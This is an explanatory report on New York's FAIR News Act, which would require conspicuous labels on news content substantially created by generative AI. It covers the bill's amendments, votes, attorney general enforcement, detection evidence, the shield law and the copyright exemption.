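# New York's FAIR News Act on AI-generated news

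## What the bill is and how it changed in the legislature

The New York Fundamental Artificial Intelligence Requirements in News Act, usually called the FAIR News Act, is a state bill (Senate S.8451, Assembly A.8962) on how news organizations use artificial intelligence (AI). The sponsors originally wanted to require publishers to label AI-generated news and have a person review it before publication, protect journalists' sources from AI systems, and limit the replacement of news workers. In June 2026 the legislature passed a much shorter bill that requires only the label and makes the state attorney general responsible for enforcement. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to act on the bill. As of early December, there were no reports that she had signed or vetoed it.

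State Senator Patricia Fahy of Albany and Assemblymember Nily Rozic of New York City, both Democrats, sponsor the bill. Rozic chairs the Assembly's Committee on Consumer Affairs and Protection, which handled the bill. Five labor organizations endorsed it at its public launch: the New York State AFL-CIO, the Writers Guild of America East, the Directors Guild of America, the NewsGuild of New York and SAG-AFTRA, an actors' union that also represents broadcast journalists.

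### What the bill means by generative AI

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video from patterns learned in existing material. The legal definition in New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) is more technical and covers models that are "self-supervised" and that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to make synthetic content.

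"Self-supervised" describes how such a model learns. To train a language model, a program hides the next word of a passage, has the model predict it, compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the model slightly. Nobody has to label the examples by hand, so the developer can repeat this step across an enormous quantity of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage. An editor who supplies a box score or a police statement and asks for 300 words will get something that reads like a news story. This basic procedure doesn't check whether the story is true. The legislature raises that concern in the findings at the start of the bill, which refer to "false or misleading content" and to plagiarism.

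Much newsroom software falls outside the definition. Fahy told the Senate that the bill does not cover ordinary tools such as spell-check and autocorrect. The introduced version had a second, much wider definition of "artificial intelligence", which included any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. The wider definition mattered for protecting sources, because a system can search a reporter's files without generating anything. The label requirement never depended on the wider definition, and the passed version omits that definition.

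### From the first print to the last

Each version of a New York bill is called a print, and each house adds a letter to its own bill number when it amends the text. Fahy's original print, S.8451, dates from 7 July 2025. Rozic introduced A.8962 on 13 August and amended it on 19 December. The amendment seems to have been meant to align the two houses' bills. It changed the short title to match Fahy's, and the New York State Assembly's *A08962 Summary* lists the resulting A.8962-A as the same bill as S.8451.

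Fahy and Rozic publicly launched the bill on 2 February 2026. The New York State Senate's press release, *Fahy, Rozic Introduce NY FAIR NEWS Act to Protect Journalists* (2026), presented it as newly introduced, although the Senate text was almost seven months old. Fahy and Rozic promised disclaimers for the public, disclosure to newsroom staff of how and when their employers use AI, review by an employee with editorial control, and safeguards for confidential material.

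Almost four months later the text changed quickly. The dated actions on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, in FastDemocracy's *Enacts the New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* and FastDemocracy's companion page for the Assembly bill, run as follows:

- 28 May 2026: Fahy amends the Senate bill, producing S.8451-A.
- 29 May: Rozic amends the Assembly bill, producing A.8962-B.
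- 1 June: Fahy amends again, producing S.8451-B.
- 3 June: the Senate moves the bill from the Internet and Technology Committee to Rules and on to the floor.
- 4 June: the Senate passes S.8451-B.
- 5 June: the Assembly takes up the Senate's text in place of its own, passes it and returns it to the Senate.

The bill's first amendment, which the New York State Senate printed as S.8451-A, removed the rules on human review, source protection and workers. It left the labeling requirement and an exemption from it for content eligible for copyright registration. The editing looks hurried, because the text still includes a long definition of "automated employment decision-making tool", a term that no remaining rule uses.

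S.8451-A also gave no official the job of enforcing the label. Neither did the introduced version, which placed a long list of duties on publishers and employers but had no enforcement clause and set no penalties. An enforcement section first appears in the Assembly's print of 29 May, and then in the Senate's print of 1 June. Judging by the dates alone, the attorney general's role seems to have entered the bill through the Assembly.

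Little time remained for further bargaining. New York's constitution normally requires a bill to sit on members' desks in its final form for three legislative days before a vote, and the Senate's last scheduled day of session was 4 June. Fahy's amendment of 1 June left just enough time for a vote by then.

| Print | Date | Label | Copyright exemption | Human review | Source protection | Worker rules | Attorney general enforcement |
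|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S.8451 | 7 July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A.8962-A (replaced A.8962 of 13 August 2025) | 19 December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| S.8451-A | 28 May 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| A.8962-B | 29 May 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| S.8451-B (passed) | 1 June 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

The July 2025 text published by the New York State Senate required a worker with the authority to approve, reject or change AI-made content to review it before publication. It also required employers of journalists to set up safeguards for sources and confidential material that AI can access. Its worker rules covered disclosure to staff, consent to the training of AI on their work, and protection against losing jobs or hours to AI.

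The print letters can be confusing because A.8962-A is a full bill and S.8451-A is a narrow one, though both are "A prints" of the same proposal. On the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025) page, the same short summary appears above all three Assembly prints and mentions only transparency requirements, although the text of A.8962-A further down the page has headings for disclosure to workers, oversight of AI systems and workplace protections. The Assembly's own summary of that print is more complete, listing those sections and an amendment to section 79-h of the Civil Rights Law, the state's shield law, which limits when courts and officials can force journalists to reveal sources and unpublished material.

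The original bill's findings survived the cuts unchanged, and they can mislead a reader who stops there. In the passed version, they still state that the government has "a strong interest in the preservation of human news work" and that there is an urgent need to keep news companies from using AI at the expense of reporters, editors, voice actors and others. But the sections that follow contain no rules about jobs. A publisher could replace its whole reporting staff with software and still comply, provided it labelled whatever the law required.

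The sponsors' public description of the bill changed along with its text. In February, they said news organizations would have to fully disclose their use of AI to journalists and media professionals. In June, they described disclosure to the public instead, in the New York State Assembly's *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News*, and called the bill a "common-sense, legally sound guardrail".

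### The votes

The Senate passed the bill 53 to 7 and the Assembly passed it 130 to 1, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). One senator was absent and two were excused.

Senators from both parties supported the FAIR News Act, though they did not always vote together that week. On the same day, the Senate split 38 to 22 on a bill to extend voting hours after disruptions at polling places. FastDemocracy's list of yes votes on Fahy's bill includes 15 of those 22 opponents, among them the Republican leader, Robert Ortt. One Republican, Anthony Palumbo, co-sponsored the FAIR News Act.

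The main critic on the floor was Senator George Borrello, a Republican from western New York. According to *The Stenographic Record* (2026) of the New York State Senate, he asked how far the bill would reach now that people get their news from TikTok and YouTube as well as from printed newspapers. Fahy answered that it was "quite narrow" and "just about disclosure". That fairly describes the rule itself but is less accurate about its range, since the bill defines news media to include websites, newsletters, podcasts and entertainment programming. Borrello said he did not disagree with the general idea, but he voted no because he thought the wording was loose and feared that the law could violate the First Amendment.

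### Where the bill stands

After both houses of New York's legislature pass a bill, the legislature holds it until the governor's office calls for it. The governor's time to decide starts only on delivery, so a bill reported as "heading to the governor's desk" in June may still be undelivered in autumn. Another tracking site, BillTrack50, lists no delivery to the governor on its page *NY S08451*. The last action listed there is the bill's return to the Senate on 5 June.

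In the latest dated evidence, from 4 November 2026, the FAIR News Act was awaiting Governor Hochul's decision. The New York Public Interest Research Group (NYPIRG), an advocacy organization, listed it in *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026) as one of 388 bills awaiting the governor, out of 759 that had passed both houses during the year. NYPIRG urged Hochul to approve it.

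Hochul called up 61 bills in mid-November, with decisions due by the day before Thanksgiving (Clark, 2026, *Senate Dems pick new deputy, lift leadership caps*). A week later, she had signed 40 of them and vetoed 21 (Clark, 2026, *Full list*). If she acted on no other bills in the meantime, more than 300 were left for the last five weeks of the year. She has until the end of the year to decide on pending bills (Lewis, 2026, *Here’s where key legislation stands with Gov. Kathy Hochul*).

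One of the bills Hochul vetoed in November is separate from the FAIR News Act but easy to confuse with it. That bill, by Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez, would have made AI platforms warn their users that answers may be inaccurate. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, said it targeted the owners, operators and licensees of generative AI systems. The FAIR News Act instead deals with what news media publish.

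When a governor acts on 61 bills at a time, most get no news story of their own, so a lack of coverage is weaker evidence that the governor hasn't decided than it would be for a famous bill. The bill's official page is a safer check than a news search. If Hochul signs the bill, it takes effect on the sixtieth day after it becomes law, so a signature on 31 December would mean a start on 1 March 2027.

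### Mistaken accounts of the bill

At least one news report credits the passed version with a rule it does not contain. Manfredi (2026), in *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content*, wrote on 9 June that the legislation also establishes safeguards for journalists. The wording closely follows the February press release, which described safeguards for journalists' sources, but the source protection rule had been removed from both houses' bills by the end of May. The report most likely reused material from the bill's launch. The same amendments removed the human review rule, so any account that says the passed version requires an editor's approval is also wrong.

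The public record also doesn't support accounts that treat the act as already law. The Post-Journal said in June that Hochul was likely to sign it, and people who repeat a prediction like that can end up stating it as fact.

Fahy said that soon after she introduced the bill in July 2025, a story appeared online falsely reporting that it had passed. The website named no directors and no source, and she believed AI had written the story.

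## What must be labelled and how the state would enforce it

The version that passed would add a new article to New York's General Business Law. Section 1801 defines the terms, section 1802 sets out the labelling requirement, and section 1803 gives the attorney general power to enforce it.

Fahy told the Senate that the false online story about the bill's passage came from National USA, a website that looked like a news site and had a name resembling *USA Today*. If AI wrote the story, as she believed, section 1802 would require a label on it. But the site has no named directors, so it's hard to see whom the state would take to court.

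### Who counts as news media

Section 1801 defines news media as "any publication or programming", in any medium, that provides "news, weather, traffic, sports, or entertainment reports or programming". The listed examples include newspapers, magazines, websites, newsletters, television, radio and podcasts. The definition doesn't depend on size, income or professional staff, so it covers both *The New York Times* and a retired teacher's emails of high school football scores to 40 neighbors.

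The word "entertainment" in the definition might cover only reports about entertainment, such as film reviews and celebrity news, or it might also cover entertainment programming itself, such as a sitcom. When Borrello asked whether sports and entertainment news would be subject to the bill, Fahy said yes, "where it's news and media content". That answer doesn't settle whether the bill covers scripted entertainment. The iHeart Podcast Union, whose members work on comedy shows such as *The Ron Burgundy Podcast*, supports the bill in the Writers Guild of America East's *NY FAIR News Act Combined Support Memos* (2026). Under the wider reading, an episode of such a show could need a label if AI wrote most of it.

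Section 1802 applies to "any news media content", but the bill doesn't define "content". Read literally, the phrase covers a newspaper's horoscope, recipes and quizzes as well as its reporting. A judge might read it more narrowly, because the findings are about news and the people who produce it.

The content need only be "accessible within the state of New York". A website run from Ohio or London meets that condition if someone in Buffalo can open it. Supporters have often described a narrower reach. In the same packet, the Writers Guild of America West referred to New York-based newspapers and websites. After the vote, the Writers Guild of America East's *Press Room* described a duty on news organizations operating in the state.

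Borrello asked how New York would deal with sources elsewhere, since the shadier ones may not even be in the United States. Fahy answered that copyright law has some international reach and that the attorney general has often enforced the law beyond the state's borders. Copyright law doesn't help much here, because the label is a state disclosure rule. The point about the attorney general holds for a publisher in Ohio, but a site with no known owner and no American assets could probably ignore a New York court order. The rule would therefore mostly affect outlets the state can identify and locate.

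The word "accessible" also leaves unclear whether the law covers archived articles. An AI-written article posted in 2024 would still be accessible after the law took effect, and section 1802 contains no cut-off date. Courts usually presume that a new duty applies only to future conduct. A publisher with a large archive might still have to argue that this presumption covers its old articles, because keeping them online is ongoing conduct.

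### How much AI is "substantial"

The bill requires a label on content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI, but doesn't define "substantially". The wording is identical in Rozic's introduced version, the New York State Assembly's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in news act* (2025). That version also had a human review rule, which applied to content made "in whole or in material part" by AI. Judges often assume that different phrases in one law have different meanings, so comparing the two might have helped a court decide what "substantially" means, but the second phrase was removed along with the human review rule.

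According to the New York State Senate transcript, Borrello pointed out in the debate that the bill left the word undefined, and he asked who would decide what it meant. Fahy replied that there was plenty of case law on the term, including in copyright, and that it was "usually where it's most". When he later asked how much human involvement an outlet would need to avoid the label, she didn't give an amount and said that nobody was stopping newsrooms from using AI.

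The passed version has no exclusion for spell-check or autocorrect. Fahy said in debate that the bill doesn't cover them, which is a sensible reading, since correcting a few words isn't substantially composing a story. The introduced version mentioned such tools only in its definition of software that makes employment decisions, which is unrelated to the label. Publishers would therefore be relying on the word "substantially" and on Fahy's remarks, which a court may consult but doesn't have to follow.

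The bill's supporters describe the threshold for labelling in different ways. In the support packet, the Writers Guild of America East refers to news content for which AI is "substantially used". The NewsGuild-CWA, a national journalists' union, describes a disclaimer "when artificial intelligence is used in any published news content", which would cover almost any newsroom that uses the technology. The Freelancers Union writes of content "generated or materially altered by AI". These are short advocacy memos and can't be expected to be as precise as a statute, but an editor who relied on the NewsGuild-CWA's description would label far more content than one who relied on Fahy's.

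Hilke Schellmann, a New York University journalism professor who studies the use of AI in hiring, thinks that even newsrooms acting in good faith could break the law. "Is polishing grammar okay but using it for research is not okay?" she asked in the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026). She called the term "very amorphous" and doubted that news organizations or a regulator could work out when it applied to each article, podcast or video.

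Her objection is strongest for work that a person and a machine share. Even if "substantially" means "mostly", an editor still has to know what to measure. The answer can change depending on whether one counts the published words or the reporting behind them:

| Item | Did AI produce most of the published words? | Did AI do most of the reporting? |
|---|---|---|
| A reporter's story after an AI grammar check | No | No |
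| A reporter's story that AI translated into Spanish | Yes | No |
| A story that AI drafted from a reporter's interview notes | Yes | No |
| A story that a reporter wrote from AI research | No | Yes |
| A story that AI assembled and wrote from other websites | Yes | Yes |

The grammar check and the assembled story are easy to classify, but the three cases in between are harder. The words "composed" and "authored" favor counting the published words, which would require a label on the Spanish translation even though a person did all the reporting. But "otherwise created" is broad enough to support the other approach.

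The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), an opinion article from a free-market think tank, predicts that outlets will respond to this uncertainty by labeling everything or giving up AI. Labeling everything would make the label less informative, because readers could no longer tell a machine-written story from one with a machine-written headline. The article also raises transcription as a doubtful case, but that seems less of a problem, at least where the transcript only helps a reporter write the story. Small outlets have more reason to worry because they are least able to pay a lawyer to settle doubtful cases.

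### Where the label goes and who applies it

Section 1802 requires a written notice placed "conspicuously" at the top of a page, webpage, image, graphic or video. Audio must begin with a spoken notice. The notice must convey that the content "was substantially created by generative artificial intelligence". Neither a note at the foot of an article nor a general AI policy elsewhere on the site would comply. A softer phrase such as "AI-assisted" probably wouldn't be enough, since it leaves out how much the AI did. A publisher may add that an editor checked the story.

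The section sets no type size and no minimum time for a notice to stay on screen. Its placement rule works better for a webpage with a single article than for other formats. If a printed page has six stories and only one is AI-written, a notice at the top could seem to cover all six. If a four-hour radio show contains one AI-written weather bulletin, the "onset of audio content" could mean the start of the show or the start of the bulletin, and only a notice at the start of the bulletin would be much use to listeners.

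The section also doesn't say who must apply the label. The grammatical subject of "shall conspicuously imprint" is "any news media content", not a person or company. The duty presumably falls on the publisher or broadcaster, but it could also fall on a reporter, a wire service or a website that republishes the story. The penalty section doesn't resolve this, because it refers only to "the defendant".

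The legislature had clearer examples of how to specify who must comply. The worker rules in the introduced version of the bill began "News media employers shall". New York's law on AI-generated performers in advertising, which Hochul signed in December 2025, applies to people who produce or create the advertisement, according to The Post-Journal.

Content "eligible for copyright registration" needs no label at all, and that exemption could remove a great deal of material from the rule.

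### From subpoena to penalty

Only the attorney general has a role in enforcement under section 1803. The section gives readers and rival publishers no right to sue. A case would go roughly like this:

1. The attorney general suspects a violation and considers applying to a court. At this stage the office can already take evidence, make its own determination of the facts and issue subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony.
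2. The office gives the defendant at least five days' notice of the application.
3. It brings a special proceeding, a streamlined type of civil case that a New York judge can often decide from written papers without a full trial.
4. If the judge finds a violation, the court may issue an injunction, an order against further violations. The state doesn't have to prove that the missing label injured anyone.
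5. The court may also impose a civil penalty of $1,000 for a first offense and $5,000 for each later one.

Because the state needn't prove injury, an accurate story could still break the law. Section 1803 also doesn't require the defendant to have acted knowingly or carelessly, and it provides no formal warning or period for correcting a mistake. A publisher could add the label during the five days' notice, but the violation would already have happened. The word "may" lets a judge decline to penalize an honest mistake.

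An injunction may worry a publisher more than a $1,000 penalty. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that a court could use one to stop publication of material without the required label, which also raises a constitutional objection. As written, the act allows an order against further violations, so an outlet could normally publish the same story with a label. This is less drastic than banning the story, but an outlet that believed no label was required would have to print one or risk contempt of court.

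The total penalty is hard to predict because the bill doesn't specify how to count offenses. Suppose an outlet publishes 20 AI-written items without labels and the attorney general brings them all in one case. If each item is an offense, the maximum is $1,000 for the first and $5,000 for each of the other 19, or $96,000. A court might instead treat all 20 items as one offense, with a maximum of $1,000. It could also decide that an offense is "subsequent" only if it was committed after a court found the first violation. All 20 items might then count as first offenses, for a maximum of $20,000.

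The same problem arises with a single story that runs in print, on a website and in a newsletter, because the bill doesn't specify whether that is one item or three. A site with 1,000 unlabeled articles would face a maximum penalty of $4,996,000 if each article counts as a separate offense, but would owe $1,000 if they all count as one. A content farm could treat the smaller amount as a business expense.

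Supporters think some outside enforcement is necessary. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild-CWA, told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that newsrooms can change their AI guidelines at will and that nobody can enforce them. The NewsGuild of New York (2026) said the bill would force media companies to be transparent and called it an important first step.

Opponents and supporters disagree about how often the attorney general would get involved. Borrello asked whether the office could examine all the news in the state for signs of AI. Fahy said no, "only where it would be challenged". The New York State Broadcasters Association's *NY Legislative Update* warns that the bill would let the attorney general examine every newsroom to see whether a story needed a disclosure. The bill's text is closer to the broadcasters' account, because it requires neither a complaint nor a minimum level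 of suspicion before an investigation. However, the attorney general could issue subpoenas only in connection with a proposed court application, and a publisher could ask a judge to quash a demand, so routine inspections of every newsroom would be hard to justify.

Calvert (2026), in *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*, adds that the copyright exemption wouldn't prevent an investigation. The attorney general may have to learn how an outlet made a story before deciding whether the exemption applies, so an outlet that didn't have to label a story could still have to answer questions about its editing.

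### Proving that AI wrote a story

A missing label is easy to see, but the attorney general would also have to show that generative AI had substantially created the content. The bill doesn't mention detection software or any other method of proof.

Some detectors of AI-written text have become quite accurate. In a 2025 working paper, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas measured how often three commercial detectors and one open-source detector mistook human writing for AI writing (a false positive) and how often they missed AI writing. The commercial detectors did better than the open-source one. The best, Pangram, had near-zero rates of both errors. It was the only one of the four that could hold false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy on AI text.

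People with the right experience can also be good at detecting AI-generated text. For their 2025 paper, *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer asked five frequent users to judge 300 articles. The majority vote was wrong about only one. The state could presumably call people like this as expert witnesses.

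These results weaken the argument that nobody can tell AI content from human content. Borrello made a similar argument, predicting that it would soon be impossible to tell them apart. Both studies date from 2025, however, and output from newer models may be harder to recognize.

If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of human-written stories, a newspaper that published 10,000 stories a year, all written by people, could expect about 50 false alarms. One flagged story would therefore be weak evidence against that newspaper. If the detector flagged 2,000, errors at that rate couldn't explain the total, and the attorney general would have good reason to investigate. The office might still struggle to prove its case on any particular story, which would matter if the court imposed a penalty for each one.

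Stories produced by both people and AI are a bigger problem for detectors. A detector analyzes only the finished text, so it might flag a machine translation of a reporter's story and pass a story that a reporter wrote from AI research. It can't determine who found the facts or how closely an editor checked the text. Text detectors also don't work on pictures or synthetic voices, which the labelling requirement also covers.

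In borderline cases, the best evidence would be the newsroom's drafts, its editing histories, the instructions that staff typed into an AI system, and the staff's testimony. The attorney general would probably need a subpoena to get it.

### Whether a subpoena for drafts would meet the shield law

New York's shield law (*N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 79-H*) protects sources and unpublished material despite "any general or specific law to the contrary", so the FAIR News Act's subpoena power wouldn't override it. The passed version of the act also no longer amends section 79-h.

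Journalists have absolute protection from contempt for refusing to reveal news they received in confidence or the identity of a confidential source, however relevant it is. If a draft contained a confidential source's account, the attorney general couldn't use contempt to obtain that part.

Other unpublished news has weaker, qualified protection. To overcome it, the attorney general would have to make a "clear and specific showing" that the news is highly material and relevant, critical or necessary to proving the case, and not obtainable from any alternative source. A judge must hold a hearing and make specific findings, and may order disclosure only of the portions that meet the test.

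An ordinary draft of a news story would very likely qualify for this protection, because the law covers unpublished news that a journalist "prepared" or obtained. The draft's relevance would be easy to show, since its file history might reveal that 700 words arrived from a chatbot at once. Necessity would be harder to show. In *Flynn v NYP Holdings Inc* (1997), a suit against a newspaper publisher, New York's Appellate Division was willing to accept that the publisher's documents were highly material and relevant, but it refused to order their disclosure because the plaintiff had not shown that they were critical or necessary to his case.

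The attorney general's argument would be stronger than Flynn's in one respect, because the central issue in a labeling case is how the outlet made the story, and the drafts might be the only direct evidence of that. But the state would also have to show that it couldn't get the evidence elsewhere. If software invoices or testimony about newsroom practice were enough, a judge could refuse to order disclosure of the drafts. If the state had only a detector score, it might struggle to make a clear and specific showing. A demand for every draft on a news site would probably fail, but a demand for the history of one non-confidential story might succeed.

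It is less clear whether the shield law protects records of software use. The law defines news as information about events or other matters of public concern, which arguably excludes a bill from an AI company or a log showing that an editor opened a chatbot. The instructions typed into the chatbot could count as news, particularly if they include a reporter's notes.

AI companies might also hold copies of reporters' notes. The privilege extends to a journalist's employer and to organizations with authority over the journalist, but an outside software supplier doesn't clearly fit that description. A journalist can also lose the protection by voluntarily disclosing the specific information to someone who isn't entitled to claim it. It is unsettled whether pasting notes into a commercial chatbot counts as such a disclosure. If it does, reporters could lose protection for material that has nothing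 to do with labels.

New York's shield law protects journalists from contempt, fines and imprisonment for refusing to disclose privileged material, but its section on non-confidential news leaves room for some penalties within a lawsuit. Under the state's civil procedure rules, for example, a judge can treat a disputed fact as settled against a party that wrongly withholds evidence. That penalty is little threat to a newspaper resisting a subpoena in someone else's lawsuit, but in a labeling case the outlet would be the defendant and might lose because it withheld its drafts.

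The shield law is also limited to newscasters and professional journalists, who work "for gain or livelihood". The labeling rule has no such condition, so the retired teacher with 40 subscribers would have to follow it, but might have no shield law protection if the attorney general demanded the drafts. A professional comedy podcast might have trouble too, because much of its unpublished material wouldn't count as news.

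### Outside content that a station didn't know was AI-made

Local stations and newspapers publish a lot of material they didn't make. A station in Albany might air a report from an overseas agency without knowing that AI wrote the script and generated the narration. The New York State Broadcasters Association objects that a station could be liable even then. It also objects that liability depends on the tools used to make a story rather than on whether the story is true.

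The bill's wording supports the broadcasters on this point. Section 1802 covers content that someone has "published, broadcast, or otherwise disseminated", which includes a rebroadcast. The missing label would be a violation whether or not the station knew about the AI. The bill makes no exception for an outlet that asked its supplier and received a false answer. It also doesn't say who must apply the label, so the station can't point to a clause that puts the duty on the agency.

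Borrello raised this problem at the end of the Senate debate. He described news programs that pick up material from around the world and asked who would be liable in New York, suggesting it might be the local outlet. He had already used his last question to Fahy, so she didn't reply directly. When she explained her vote a few minutes later, she spoke of the public's right to know whether journalists or machines had produced the news, but didn't mention rebroadcast content.

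Her earlier answers offer a partial defense. She said that the attorney general would act only on a challenge and could pursue publishers outside New York, which suggests that a local station needn't be the first target. She also gave an example in which the republisher is at fault. Casey Seiler, editor of the Albany *Times Union*, has written repeatedly about local outlets that use AI to rework stories by the paper's reporters without credit or payment. A rule that covered only the original creator might be easier for such an outlet to evade. But such an outlet uses the AI itself, so the law could cover it and still spare a station that had been misled.

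In separate comments on deceptive AI, the New York State Broadcasters Association asked the state to direct enforcement at the content's creator rather than at broadcasters. That would protect careful stations, but also careless ones that never asked where their footage came from. A duty limited to outlets that knew, or should have known, that AI had substantially made the content would still protect careful stations while holding careless ones responsible.

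Without a change like that, stations would have to protect themselves by contract. They could require agencies and freelancers to declare substantial AI use and to pay any penalty caused by a false declaration. A national network could probably get such terms, but a small station buying a standard news feed might have to accept whatever the agency offered.

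## The copyright exemption and how much it leaves to label

In the text that the New York State Senate passed, the labeling rule ends with an exemption: "If the content is eligible for copyright registration such disclosure requirement shall not apply." American copyright covers only human-authored work. A publisher therefore has to label an item only if generative AI substantially created it and no person contributed enough to qualify for copyright.

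The exemption makes the need for a label depend on federal copyright law, and it also raises the threshold for requiring one. Even if "substantially" means "mostly", as Fahy suggested, a mostly machine-made item needs no label if it contains enough human work for a copyright.

The exemption requires only that content be "eligible", so publishers don't have to register anything. Copyright begins when someone creates a work, and registration with the U.S. Copyright Office is a separate step. The office examines about half a million applications a year, according to its court brief, *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). In a labeling case, a New York judge would often have to work out whether the office would have registered a work that nobody submitted.

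### Why copyright needs a human author

The federal Copyright Act protects "original works of authorship". In *Feist* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that a work needs very little creativity to be original, but that effort alone doesn't make it original. Copyright doesn't protect facts or ideas, so any newspaper may report that a company's profits rose. The reporter's copyright covers the story's wording and the way the reporter selected and arranged the material.

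*Thaler v. Perlmutter* applied the human authorship rule to AI. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture and named his software, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and in 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed. The judges pointed out that a copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and that some rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children. Those provisions make little sense if the author is a machine.

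The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026. It gave no reasons, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). The court could still take up human authorship in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026). Most newsrooms that use AI play some part in making the work, but *Thaler* leaves open how much a person must contribute for copyright to apply, because Thaler said he played no part in making the picture.

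### How the Copyright Office treats different uses of AI

The most detailed guidance on that question is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). A court doesn't have to follow it, but would probably take it seriously.

Using AI as a tool doesn't affect copyright. The Copyright Office's examples include removing a crowd from a film scene and asking a chatbot for an outline that a writer then develops in her own words. Writer Beware's *Generative AI and Copyrightability* (2025), which applies the guidance to authors, adds speech-to-text software and help with editing. Copyright depends on how someone uses the system, so using a chatbot to correct a reporter's punctuation has a different result from using the same chatbot to write an entire story.

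A larger human work can also contain AI output and keep its copyright. A film with AI-generated background art is eligible for copyright, although the art alone is not. In 2023 the Copyright Office reached a similar result for *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with human-written text and pictures from the image generator Midjourney. The copyright covered the text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the pictures themselves.

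The U.S. Copyright Office considers AI output uncopyrightable if a person contributes only prompts, because a prompt conveys what the user wants but the system determines how to express it. The office tested a long prompt for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The resulting picture included a human hand holding the newspaper, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. Revising a prompt hundreds of times doesn't change this, in the office's view, because each attempt only produces another result to accept or reject. By the same reasoning, an editor who asks a chatbot for ten versions of a story and publishes the best one has no copyright in it.

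A person can still add authorship to AI output by editing or rearranging it creatively, and the copyright then covers those changes. A person who gives the system their own writing or drawing to work from is also the author of whatever part of it remains perceptible in the result.

### The pending case about prompts

The office's view of prompts is disputed. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the office that a person whose detailed instructions shape the output should count as its author. But the Authors Guild, a writers' organization, compared repeated prompting to spinning a roulette wheel until a good result comes up.

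That disagreement is now before a federal court in Colorado, in *Allen v. Perlmutter*. Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a state art competition. He said he had entered prompts at least 624 times before choosing a picture, which he then touched up in Photoshop and enlarged. He applied for registration in September 2022, and the Copyright Office refused because he wouldn't disclaim the part Midjourney had generated. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) reported that he asked the court to overturn the refusal in August 2025.

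Allen argues that the picture reflects his creative decisions and that the law has long protected works that involve some luck, including photographs. The government answers that a photographer controls elements such as pose, lighting and camera angle, while Allen could only accept or reject each image Midjourney produced. This answer is good for the software Allen used in 2022 but less convincing for newer systems that let a user change one part of an image at a time. The government expressly leaves those systems out of the case in its brief.

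The case was still pending on 28 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). A ruling for Allen wouldn't bind New York's courts, but if they adopted the same view, an outlet could claim the exemption for articles it had carefully prompted. The label would then apply to far fewer articles without any change to New York's law. A ruling against him might settle little, since the court could uphold the refusal solely because he wouldn't disclaim the AI material.

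Other disputes are testing the office's view. One in California concerns Tung Tung Sahur, an internet character that a young Indonesian man made in 15 minutes with seven prompts. Mark McKenna, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks the character might qualify for copyright. He said in WNYC's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (August 2026) that how much human involvement the law requires is still unsettled.

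### When part of an item is eligible

The U.S. Copyright Office conceded in the Allen brief that Allen "likely could have successfully registered the Work" if he had disclaimed the machine-made part. Its lawyers described his own changes as modest and said the office had registered thousands of works that people made with AI. A picture that came mostly from a machine can therefore be eligible for registration after some touching up. On the plain wording of the exemption in New York's bill, it would then need no label.

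A court could reject that conclusion. The Copyright Office requires applicants to disclaim AI material if there is more than a trivial amount of it, so a judge might decide that an item is "eligible" only if the publisher could register it without disclaiming anything. But the exemption would then exempt very little, since an item that AI substantially created will nearly always contain more than a trivial amount of AI material. Judges usually try to avoid interpretations that leave a sentence of a law with no effect.

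They are also wary of exceptions that leave little of the rule in force, and the generous reading risks creating one. Still, that reading fits the bill's wording better, and others have read the bill in much the same way. Calvert, for example, expects the exemption to protect many stories that journalists write with some AI help.

### Six newsroom examples

The table below uses the generous reading and the Copyright Office's current view of prompts. "Probably" and "uncertain" mark results that a court might change.

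| Item | Did AI substantially create it? | Is it eligible for copyright? | Does it need a label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reported story that uses a machine transcript | No | Yes | No |
| An AI-written earnings brief that nobody read before publication | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same brief after an editor's rewrite | Uncertain | Yes, if the rewrite is creative | Probably not |
| An AI image above a human-written story | The image, yes; the page, no | The image, no; the page, yes | Probably, on the image |
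| A synthetic voice reading a human-written script | Uncertain | Probably | Probably not |
| A machine translation of a human-written article | Probably | Uncertain | Uncertain |

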